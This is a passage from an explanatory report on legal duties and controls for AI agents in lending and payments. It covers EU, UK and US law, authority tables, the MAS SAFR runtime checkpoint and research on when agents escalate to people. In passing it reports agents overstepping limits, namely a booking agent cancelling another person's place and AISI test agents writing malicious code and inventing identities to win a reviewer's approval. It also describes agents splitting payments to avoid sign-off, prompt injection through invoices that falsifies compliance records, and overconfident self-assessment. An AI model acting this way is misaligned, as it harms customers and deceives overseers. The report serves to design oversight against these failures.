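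The third condition is that the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The CJEU looked at what lenders did with the score. According to the German court, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that the score played a determining role and significantly affected the applicant. Calculating the score was therefore an automated decision in its own right, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it.

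The Court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the lender would have that duty but generally not the information. OQ could ask both and still not learn why she couldn't borrow.

The result is sensible, but the reasoning is a little strained. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic law blog, points out that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. If lenders in another case often lent to people with poor scores, the same kind of score might fall outside Article 22. So a scoring company's legal duties depend partly on how lenders use its scores, which it may find hard to monitor.

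In the law-firm commentary *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Boardman notes that the judgment places the Article 22 duties on the credit agency as well as the lender. A company that sells lending agents could be in a similar position if it runs the agent itself and sends its customers a recommendation on each applicant.

### If staff nearly always accept the agent's recommendation

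Many lenders would like an agent to recommend whether to lend and a loan officer to decide. After SCHUFA, it is risky to assume that this arrangement avoids Article 22. Software produces the agent's recommendation, just as it produced the score in that case, and if officers refuse almost everyone the agent recommends refusing, the recommendation plays a determining role.

The Law360 legal commentary *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. The CJEU ruled on the score and did not examine what any loan officer had done, so this interpretation goes slightly beyond what the court said.

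A bank that runs its own agent could also argue that its case is different, because the Court referred to circumstances with three parties. Much of the Court's concern was that the borrower couldn't get an explanation from either company. That problem doesn't arise when one bank runs the agent and makes the decision, because it has all the information. A court might then treat the agent's recommendation and the officer's approval as a single decision and ask whether the officer contributed anything to it.

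This argument may not help the bank much, because if the officer contributed nothing, the single decision was automated too. It helps only a bank whose officers really consider the cases, and that bank is already in a fairly good position.

A careful officer will usually agree with a good agent, so high agreement doesn't prove that officers are rubber-stamping, or approving proposals without examining them. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 applications and recommends approving 900 and refusing 100. The officers turn down 20 of the 900 and lend to one of the 100. They agree with the agent 97.9% of the time overall, but they follow 99% of its recommended refusals. The refusal figure is closer to what mattered in SCHUFA, and a bank that reports only overall agreement could miss a problem with refusals.

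Even a 99% agreement rate might be justified if the 100 applicants plainly couldn't afford the loans. The bank would need other evidence that the officer reviewed the applications, such as notes showing which documents she opened and why she agreed. It could also give officers some applications without the agent's recommendation to see whether they reach the same result. Telling officers to overrule the agent more often would improve the figure but make some decisions worse.

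The CJEU set no percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score. A cautious lender would assume that Article 22 applies to recommendations its staff almost always follow. It would then identify an exception it can rely on and offer human review. This adds little work if consumer-credit law already requires the lender to offer review.

### What the lender has to explain

A right to contest a decision isn't much use to someone who doesn't know the reason for it. The CJEU dealt with this problem in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient.

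Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information that made her credit look very good, which did little to explain the refusal. It said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

The CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The company can't refuse to explain because its system is complex.

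The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell a borrower that it used a monthly income of €1,900 and would have approved the loan at €2,300. The borrower could then check the first figure against her payslips and see what would have to change.

An agent makes this harder because it may read six documents for one applicant and two for another. If the bank later asks why it recommended a refusal, the agent may give a fluent but inaccurate account of what it did. The Court's test concerns what the company *actually applied*, so the bank should record the documents, figures and rules the agent used at the time. It can then rerun the case with a different income figure to see whether the recommendation changes. If the agent gives different answers to identical cases, one rerun is weak evidence,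 and the bank may do better to use a fixed program for the final calculation.

A company can still protect trade secrets, but it can't simply refuse to answer. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the borrower's and decides how much she may see. The CJEU ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A bank that buys an agent therefore needs a contract that lets it obtain this information from the supplier.

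### Human review of consumer credit from November 2026

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a right that is easier to use than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only when a decision is based *solely* on automated processing of personal data, while Article 18 of the directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" such processing. A borrower therefore keeps her right under the directive even if a loan officer approved the decision, and she doesn't have to prove that the officer rubber-stamped it.

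The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must tell her without delay and, where applicable, explain that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the result.

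*Neue Regeln für Kredite*, a consumer guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, summarizes the right more narrowly. It describes a right to have a person check and explain a decision that the lender made automatically. A lender that followed only this summary might wrongly exclude cases in which an AI agent prepared the assessment and an officer signed it.

Article 18 doesn't specify how senior the reviewer must be or how quickly she must answer. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone who didn't handle the original application. A lender could probably technically comply by having the same officer look at the same summary again. A new reviewer with the original documents is much more likely to find a mistake.

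The directive applies to consumer loans of up to €100,000. It removes the old €200 minimum and brings in many buy-now-pay-later products, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). A shop's payment partner may therefore need to offer human review of a credit decision on a €90 pair of shoes. According to Calea Europeană's Romanian news report *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026), most existing contracts stay under the earlier rules and mortgages are outside the directive. If the self-employed electrician with the $300,000 mortgage lived in the EU, she couldn't use Article 18, though Article 22 of the GDPR could still protect her.

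The EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. Legal 500 reports that Ireland's regulations took effect on that date, and the FMA gives the same date for Austria. *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker by the compliance company Vixio, lists France's legislation as finished in September 2025. In Germany, a Bundestag paper describes changes to the Civil Code, and *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), an article on the business site Mittelstand Cafe, says banks should expect the new rules from the same November date.

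The Bundestag paper also explains that the directive aims at full harmonisation, so in principle countries may not adopt stricter or weaker consumer protection within its scope. This would probably hinder a national parliament that wanted to require a person to approve every consumer loan in advance.

Article 18 also makes mistaken approvals more expensive for lenders. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. If the lender got the assessment wrong, it can't later cancel the loan or change it to the borrower's disadvantage for that reason, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. For example, if an agent counts one salary twice and approves a €40,000 loan, the lender is still bound by the contract. Lenders therefore have a financial reason to check large approvals beforehand, even though the directive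 doesn't require this.

### What the AI Act will add

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) treats an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. An agent that recommends whether to lend to the electrician would probably be high-risk, while one that only looks for fraud in her payments would not. The exception doesn't affect the GDPR, so a bank that uses the fraud agent to freeze her account still has to consider Article 22.

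Article 14 of the Act requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

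A lender could meet these Article 14 duties by having someone watch the agent and step in when necessary, without a person signing off on each loan. The article requires people to confirm individual results for only one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have required one person to confirm each credit decision, but they chose not to.

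Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects her. She can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, this right applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so it may matter more for mortgages than for loans under the Consumer Credit Directive.

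The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so borrowers probably can't rely on it before then either. Until then, borrowers' rights come mainly from the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

### The UK allows the decision and requires a remedy

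The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate most decisions that significantly affect a borrower. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the borrower's data, and tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

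In return, the lender must give the borrower information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards are close to the rights an EU borrower has when a lender uses the contract exception. The main difference is that a British lender doesn't have to show that automation was necessary.

The safeguards apply when a decision involved no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, the lender must consider how much it relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A loan officer who clicks through 400 recommendations a day would struggle to show meaningful involvement. The Act also lets the government make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

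The UK's test depends more directly on the officer's involvement than the test in SCHUFA did. British courts may consider the CJEU's reasoning, but a judgment from 2023 doesn't bind them. If the officer's involvement was meaningful, the borrower has no right to human intervention under the new articles. An EU consumer in the same position would still have her right under the Consumer Credit Directive.

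### The US requires reasons but not a reviewer

The main American law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination in lending. It requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender takes adverse action, the applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons. The lender can send the statement automatically or tell her that she may request it.

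Adverse action includes revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, and refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. An agent could therefore trigger the duty by cutting a credit line as well as by rejecting an application. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act also protects businesses.

A lender has the same duty to give reasons whether a person or an agent made the decision. If it can't find out why its agent refused someone, it can't write an accurate statement of reasons, so it shouldn't let that agent refuse people. The duty is a useful restriction on opaque systems even if nobody complains.

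In the United States, a loan applicant has no general federal right to have a person reconsider her case. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it with the credit agency, which must investigate. She can't use that process to correct the lender's AI agent if it misread her payslip. Some mortgage borrowers who are struggling to repay have a narrower right of appeal, and state law can add other rights.

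### Approval before a decision and review after it

The laws differ in when they bring in a person:

| Law | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Genuine human involvement, unless an exception applies | Human intervention on request when the lender uses an exception |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | No approval required | Explanation and human review on request, even if an officer took part |
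| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | People able to oversee and stop the system, but no approval of each loan | Explanation of the system's role; no right to a new decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No approval required for most decisions | Human intervention on request if no person was meaningfully involved |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No approval required | Specific reasons; no right to human review |

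Reviewing refusals afterwards, on request, takes much less staff time. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applications a month and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Checking every refusal beforehand would take about 667 hours a month. If 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review, the lender needs about 33 hours. It can then afford experienced reviewers, who consider real objections instead of working through a long queue of ordinary cases.

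The saving depends on most applicants not asking for a human decision. Some won't ask because the refusal was correct. Others won't notice the sentence about their rights or will be too embarrassed to argue with a bank. Some may need the money quickly and go to a more expensive lender instead. A low number of requests is therefore weak evidence that the agent makes few mistakes. The lender could check a random sample of uncontested refusals, which would also show whether the people who complain are the ones with good cases.

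Human review can also come too late to undo the harm. A reviewer can reverse a refused loan for a new kitchen a week later with little damage done. But a buyer who lost a house because the lender refused the mortgage won't get it back if the lender later reverses the refusal. A bank has good reason to involve a person before making decisions like this, even where human review afterwards would satisfy the law.

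### One refused application in three legal systems

Suppose a nurse applies to borrow 12,000 in her local currency to replace her kitchen. She usually takes home 2,600 a month and pays 500 towards existing debts. The new loan would add about 250 a month, bringing her total payments to 29% of her income, well below the lender's limit of 40%. But one payslip covers a month in which she took unpaid leave and earned 1,300. The lender's agent treats this as her normal income, calculates that payments would take up 58% of it, and refuses her within a minute.

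In Ireland, the lender needs an exception under Article 22 because nobody took part in the decision. It must tell the nurse without delay that it has refused her application, that the assessment was automated and that she can ask for a person to review it. She asks for an explanation and learns that the lender used an income of 1,300. She sends three more payslips, and a loan officer who can approve the loan reviews the assessment. If an officer had signed the original refusal, the nurse could still have asked for all of this under the Consumer Credit Directive.

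In the UK, the lender doesn't need one of the EU's exceptions, but it must tell the nurse about the decision and let her object and obtain human intervention. She can therefore send the same payslips and probably get the same result. If an officer signed the refusal, the lender might claim that a person was meaningfully involved. The nurse could answer that anyone who had opened the other payslips would have seen the mistake. That is a decent argument, but a careful officer can also miss something, so the error alone doesn't prove that the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful.

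In the United States, the lender has to send the decision within 30 days and give specific reasons for a refusal, either with the decision or on request. These rights are the same whether or not an officer signed the refusal. Suppose a borrower is refused because her income is too low for the amount requested. She may guess that her payslip caused the problem and call the lender, which may well look again because it wants her business. But federal law doesn't require it to, and the stated reason might not include the income figure the agent used.

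Now suppose the agent makes the opposite mistake. Another applicant normally earns 1,300, but one payslip includes a large holiday bonus and shows 2,600. The agent approves the same loan, and he will have to spend 58% of his usual income on debt. He is pleased and has no reason to ask for a review in any of the three systems. Unless the lender checks his income before it pays out, nobody may notice the error until he misses a payment.

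## How does a bank set the point at which an agent must stop and ask?

If an agent approves a loan by mistake, the borrower has little reason to complain, so a bank needs to decide in advance which proposals a person must see. It can start by listing in a table what the agent may do alone and building those limits into its payment and loan systems. It can then adjust the limits by comparing the losses that reviewers prevent with what the reviews cost. Some of these figures are hard to estimate, and some harms and duties can't be expressed in money.

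### An authority table for an agent

Supervisors want clear triggers for human approval, and an authority table is a simple way to write them down. The table assigns one of four outcomes to each action that an agent proposes. The agent may act alone, act and notify an employee, or ask first and wait for sign-off. The fourth outcome is "never", which means that the agent may not act even with approval, so an employee has to do the work.

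The limits below are invented, for an agent that handles payments and loan accounts at a consumer bank:

| | Act | Act and notify | Ask first | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $500 | Over $500, up to $3,000 | Over $3,000, up to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Reversibility | Bank can undo it at any time | Bank can undo it until the end of the day | Bank may be unable to undo it | Gives up the bank's claim on a house |
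| Effect on the customer | None, or one the customer asked for | Short delay | Changes what the customer owes, or blocks their money | Starts repossession of a home |
| Novelty | Same payee and usual amount | Same payee, unusual amount | New payee | Kind of action the bank has never tested |
| Uncertainty | All records agree | Minor detail missing | Records disagree about a name, amount or account | Agent can't identify the customer |

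When rows give different outcomes, the strictest one applies. Suppose a customer asks the agent to send $2,000 to her landlord, whom she has paid 30 times, but the account number she gives doesn't match the bank's records. The amount alone would lead only to a notification. Because of the mismatch, the agent has to ask first, and an employee can call the customer to find out whether a thief has sent her false payment details.

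A table like this needs written exceptions. Instant payments are hard to recover, so under the reversibility row a person would have to approve even a $12 payment. The bank might exempt payments under $500 to payees the customer has paid before.

Software can easily check a payment's amount, but checking for novelty or uncertainty takes more work. The bank can count earlier payments to the same payee to test for novelty, and compare the account numbers in two documents to test for uncertainty. Telling the agent to ask whenever it is unsure would be much simpler, but the limit would then depend on the agent's confidence in its own work.

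An employee who receives a notice also needs time to act on it. If the agent queues a $2,000 payment at 4:50 pm and the bank sends its payments at 5:00, she has ten minutes. The bank could hold the agent's payments for an hour, which would annoy a few customers but give the employee a realistic chance to stop a bad payment.

### Why the bank also needs cumulative limits

If a bank's only rule is that an agent must ask before making a payment over $500, the agent could make 10,000 payments of $499 overnight and send out almost $5 million without asking anyone. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, an opinion article about customers' agents, warns that one could make thousands of transactions overnight. A bank's own agent could work just as fast.

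A cumulative limit caps the total an agent can pay out over a period without asking. If the agent has never paid out more than $180,000 in a day on its own authority, the bank might set a daily limit of $250,000, after which the agent has to ask before every payment. The directors then know how much the agent can send out in a day before a person gets involved, and can decide whether the bank could afford to lose that much.

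The bank should count the total an agent has sent over the previous 24 hours rather than by calendar day. Otherwise an agent with a $250,000 limit could send that amount at 11:55 pm and again at 12:05 am, or $500,000 in ten minutes. The bank should also count all its agents together, since five copies with a limit of $250,000 each could send $1.25 million.

Keeping a separate total for each payee and customer helps a bank catch split payments. An agent may split a payment without intending to deceive anyone. If its task is to clear a backlog of invoices and a $900 payment has to wait for sign-off, it may try two payments of $450 because they go through faster.

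Small lending decisions can add up in the same way. Suppose a lender caps debt payments at 40% of income but lets its agent approve borrowers at up to 41%. Each loan above the cap is only slightly riskier than the policy allows. But if the agent approves 3,000 of them in a year, the lender in effect has a new credit policy that no committee agreed to. The lender could prevent this by limiting such approvals to, say, 2% of each month's loans.

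A cumulative limit can also stop legitimate payments. On the last day of the month, when many companies pay their staff, the agent might reach its limit by noon. An employee with enough authority could raise that day's limit in advance, which is safer than raising it at noon with hundreds of customers waiting.

### Why the limit must sit in the bank's systems

If a bank writes all these limits into the agent's instructions, the agent might misread or get around them. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary by a security specialist, describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. This moved the man from fourth to third, but the agent couldn't undo the cancellation.

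SC Media also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 122 safety-evaluation runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. These were tests, some designed to put agents under stress, so the numbers don't measure how often a bank's agent would break a rule. But the results are a good reason not to let an agent enforce its own limits.

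The payment system should reject any payment that exceeds the agent's authority, regardless of the agent's instructions. The agent also shouldn't have access to the settings that hold the limits.

According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break*, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. If an employee approves $2,000 to the landlord's old account, the payment system should accept only that payment, and the agent should need a new approval to change even one digit of the account number. Each approval should also work only once, so that the agent can't pay the rent twice.

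PYMNTS describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and carry out the same payment. Banks already apply this rule to staff through maker-checker controls. An agent can break the rule by accident if one department lets it add suppliers, another lets it approve invoices and a third lets it send payments, even though each permission may look harmless to the manager who granted it.

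Banks also have a legal reason to set strict technical limits. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that no legally recognised framework exists for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. If a bank lets an agent exceed its written limit, it may therefore find it hard to predict who will bear the loss, so preventing the payment is better.

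### How SAFR checks an action before it happens

The most detailed public design for such a check is in *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), an industry white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the moment when the agent tries to act. Eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, helped develop the paper, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore reports that the paper is aimed at agents that do tasks such as starting payments, approving credit applications and settling insurance claims.

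SAFR puts a checkpoint between the agent's decision and the system that would carry it out. To pass the checkpoint, the agent submits a "governance envelope". Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision.

The checkpoint first compares the agent's identity with a register of known agents. It then looks up the relevant rules in a controls repository, which holds the institution's policies, legal requirements, product rules and any instructions from the customer. A "disposition engine" checks the proposed action against those rules, then executes it automatically, lets it proceed but flags it for review, escalates it to a person or denies it. These four outcomes closely match the four columns of the authority table.

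Suppose an agent proposes to pay a cleaning contractor $12,400. The agent is on the register and may pay approved suppliers up to $20,000. But the account number on the invoice doesn't match the one on file, so the checkpoint escalates the payment to an employee. She sees the invoice, the account number on file and the agent's reason for paying, and calls the contractor on a number she already has.

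*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that the white paper uses to calibrate the outcome: reversibility, financial materiality, severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. The authority table above has no row for regulatory sensitivity, and a bank might well add one. The white paper deals with uncertainty partly through separate checks on the quality of the agent's evidence. Some of these checks only estimate a probability, whereas a check on whether a payment exceeds $20,000 gives a definite answer.

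The white paper also criticises how firms escalate decisions now. Boksic quotes its description of a typical escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A bank can fix this by giving each escalation a named reviewer and a deadline.

The envelope is a weak point in SAFR because the agent fills it in. A thief could hide instructions in an invoice that make the agent report checks it never made. According to Boksic, the white paper recognises that a sophisticated attack could produce a false but consistent account. He suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of the messages the agent sent to other systems. The suggestion is good, though his company, Treblle, sells software that records those messages.

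Fintech News Singapore explains that a bank can either build an agent that produces the envelope itself or install a gateway that intercepts messages from an existing agent. The gateway has the advantage of capturing what the agent actually sends, but it may capture less about the agent's reason for sending it.

*Singapore*, a commentary by the consultancy Charltons Quantum, compares the checkpoint to four-eyes approval at machine speed, with the approval logic written as code. The comparison slightly overstates what the code can do, because a second employee can notice something that no rule mentions, such as a regular customer suddenly writing in a different style.

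Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a hint of future guidance. Charltons Quantum still expects inspectors to ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to influence its supervision. That may happen, but banks in Singapore don't currently have to adopt SAFR.

There is little public evidence about how well the MAS framework works. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists uses in payments and treasury, wealth management and client engagement. None of these is a lending decision, although the framework is also meant for agents that approve credit. Each institution must fill in the controls repository itself, so the bank still has to choose the thresholds at which an agent must stop and ask.

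### Records that help a bank adjust its limits

Under SAFR, the audit log is append-only, so nobody can change or delete earlier entries without leaving a trace. According to a list Boksic quotes, the log includes the envelope, the authority the checkpoint compared it with, the rules applied, the outcome, the basis for that outcome and the time taken at each stage.

When a decision goes to a person, the bank should also record what she saw, which documents she opened, what she decided and why. Otherwise the bank will know that she approved a payment in 40 seconds but not whether she looked at the invoice.

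The bank should later record what happened to the payment or loan. If the contractor never received the $12,400, someone needs to link that to the original approval. This is tedious work, particularly for loans that go bad three years later, but without it the bank can't estimate how often the agent is wrong.

### When does a review pay for itself?

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, so she stops 12 mistakes and misses eight. Each review costs $25 in staff time and delay, so reviewing all 1,000 proposals costs $25,000.

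She may also block good proposals by mistake. If she blocks 5% of the 980 good ones, the bank loses $200 in business and apologies on each of those 49. This adds $9,800, bringing the total cost to $34,800. Since she stops 12 of the agent's mistakes, the review breaks even if each would have cost $2,900.

More generally, a review pays when:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

The left side is the loss that the bank expects a review to prevent. It is the product of the chance that the proposal is wrong (*p*), the share of wrong proposals the reviewer catches (*r*) and the loss if the bank carries out a wrong one (*L*). The right side is the cost of the review and delay (*c*) plus the expected cost of blocking a good proposal, which depends on the chance that the reviewer blocks a good one (*f*) and the cost of doing so (*G*).

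The break-even loss depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. With the other figures unchanged, it is roughly:

| Proposals that are wrong | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $58,300 | $116,600 |
| 2% | $2,900 | $5,800 |
| 10% | $570 | $1,130 |

A single limit for all payments would waste a lot of reviewers' time. If payments to regular payees are wrong 0.1% of the time and payments to new payees 10% of the time, the bank should start reviewing payments to new payees at much smaller amounts than payments to regular ones.

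The loss is only the part of the payment that the bank doesn't recover. If the bank expects to recover 70% of a misdirected payment, a loss of $2,900 corresponds to a payment of about $9,700. For a loan, the bank would have to estimate how much a borrower it should have turned down is likely to repay.

A new agent has no record, so the bank has to guess its error rate or have people check all its proposals for a while. Even if they find no mistakes in 300 proposals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 proposals without a mistake, and it would have to start again if its supplier replaced the underlying model.

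The cost of a check can also change. Some banks will use a second AI system to check an agent's work before a person sees it. According to an opinion article on Singapore Law Watch, AI companies currently sell their services for less than they cost to run, which makes both the work and the checking look cheaper than they are. If prices rise, a bank that sends every payment through an AI check might have to recalculate.

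### Why poor review can seem to justify less review

If the reviewer catches 30% of mistakes instead of 60%, the break-even loss doubles from $2,900 to $5,800. Under the formula, it then seems that a bank can let its agent act alone on larger payments because its reviewers are worse. This is awkward, since a bank could loosen its limits by leaving poor review unfixed.

A bad review may not be worth its cost, as the formula implies. But the formula compares that review only with no review. The bank could also give reviewers more time and better documents, or ban the agent from the task and have staff do the work.

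Suppose a slower review costs $35 and catches 80% of mistakes. Suppose also that staff could do the whole task without the agent for $50 a case and get three in 1,000 wrong. The total costs for 1,000 cases, including the mistakes that get through, would be:

| Arrangement | Each mistake costs $4,000 | Each mistake costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Review catches 30% | $90,800 | $314,800 |
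| Review catches 60% | $66,800 | $194,800 |
| Slower review catches 80% | $60,800 | $124,800 |
| Staff do the work themselves | $62,000 | $110,000 |

If mistakes cost $4,000, the poor review is the worst of the five arrangements. A bank that compared it only with letting the agent act alone would remove the reviewer and save $10,800, but improving the review would save $30,000.

If mistakes cost $20,000, banning the agent costs about a third as much as using it with the poor review. A bank might be satisfied with the poor review because it is better than no review, but using the agent would make sense only if the agent became more accurate or the review improved.

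Everything here depends on the share of mistakes that reviewers really catch, which a bank has to measure rather than assume.

### Can an agent judge when to ask?

A bank could also let the agent estimate its own chance of being wrong and use that estimate in the formula. Selective prediction is the research term for letting a system decline to answer difficult cases. In "learning to defer", a system learns to make predictions and to recognise which cases an outside expert should handle.

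DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, use a formula close to the one above but assume that the reviewer catches every mistake and never blocks a good proposal. The agent should then escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. With a $25 review and a $2,900 loss, that threshold is 99.1%. With the imperfect reviewer from the earlier example, the threshold should be 98%, so assuming a perfect reviewer leads to more escalation than the costs justify.

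The researchers tested eight language models, the kind of AI that most agents run on, on several sets of past human decisions. One set contained 20,000 loan applications, half of them accepted. In most tests, the researchers gave a model a few facts about a case and a statistic, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

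Every model escalated less when the statistic indicated that it was more likely to be right. But the models escalated at very different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. If a bank switched from one to the other without changing its instructions, its review queue could grow or shrink sharply.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also worked out the accuracy implied by the models' behavior when the models had no statistic. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual groups of cases it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments.

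Better instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as an escalation and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly whether to escalate 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A smaller model that they trained to write out the calculation got almost every case right.

Without the statistic, that trained model still invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. An agent can apply the formula well if the bank supplies a measured error rate, but it shouldn't make up the rate itself.

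The study judged loan decisions by whether they matched the lender's, not by whether the borrower repaid. Most of the models it tested were fairly small even when it came out, and much stronger ones are now available. Newer models may be better at judging themselves, but the larger models in the study weren't reliably better at this, so a bank should test the one it plans to use.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a different approach, in which software estimates an agent's chance of success during a task and can hand the task to a stronger AI model partway through. This may be a cheap way to fix some errors before a person sees them, but the stronger model's approval isn't a human sign-off.

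### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses an average error rate, which doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or all at once. An agent that handles 1,000 payments a day with a 2% error rate could make 20 mistakes every day. It could also make none for 49 days and then get all 1,000 wrong on the fiftieth if a software update made it read a decimal point as a comma.

Cumulative limits contain this kind of failure, and random checks help find it. Suppose an update causes the agent to misread one invoice in ten. If staff check 100 random payments that day and catch 60% of the mistakes among them, the chance that they find none is only about 0.2%. This assumes that they miss mistakes by chance. If their screen doesn't show the invoice, they may miss every one.

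Rare large losses are harder to deal with because the bank's own data may not contain any. Suppose one payment in 100,000 leads to a $50 million loss. The average loss is then $500 per payment, which would easily justify a $25 review. But a bank that had made 50,000 payments would have about a 61% chance of never having seen such a loss, and might estimate the risk as zero. Even if it estimated the average correctly, a bank with $40 million in capital could not survive one such loss. The bank needs a firm cap on these payments, however good the agent's record is.

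A bank that counts only its own losses will also review too little. If an agent wrongly blocks a tenant's rent payment, the bank may lose $50 in staff time and compensation, while the tenant pays a $300 late fee and could eventually lose her home. The bank should count her loss in *L* even if she would never recover it from the bank. It should also count the harm to customers when a reviewer blocks a good payment, so including customers' losses doesn't always lead to more review.

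Using the formula may also result in more reviews than the staff can do properly. Giving them all of those reviews would probably lower the share of mistakes they catch, which is fixed in the formula. Until the bank can hire more people, it should prioritize the reviews that prevent the most loss per minute. Suppose a loan review takes 30 minutes and prevents an average loss of $600, while a payment review takes three minutes and prevents $90. The loan review saves $20 a minute and the payment review $30, so the payments should come first even though each review prevents a smaller loss. The loans can wait for a reviewer, but the bank shouldn't let the agent approve them just because the queue is long.

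Finally, a bank can't use the formula to escape a legal duty. An EU consumer who is entitled to human review of a refused loan keeps that right even if the review costs $60 and the average mistake costs the bank $10. A sanctions ban applies to a $40 payment as well as to an $80,000 one. The bank should therefore first mark the cases where the law requires human involvement or forbids the action, and use the formula only for the rest.

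## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human sign-off is worth requiring only if reviewers catch a good share of the agent's mistakes, and the evidence that they do is weak. In a European experiment, bank and recruitment staff did not keep an AI system's bias out of their choices. At Citibank in 2020, three people approved a transaction that sent out about $900 million by mistake.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

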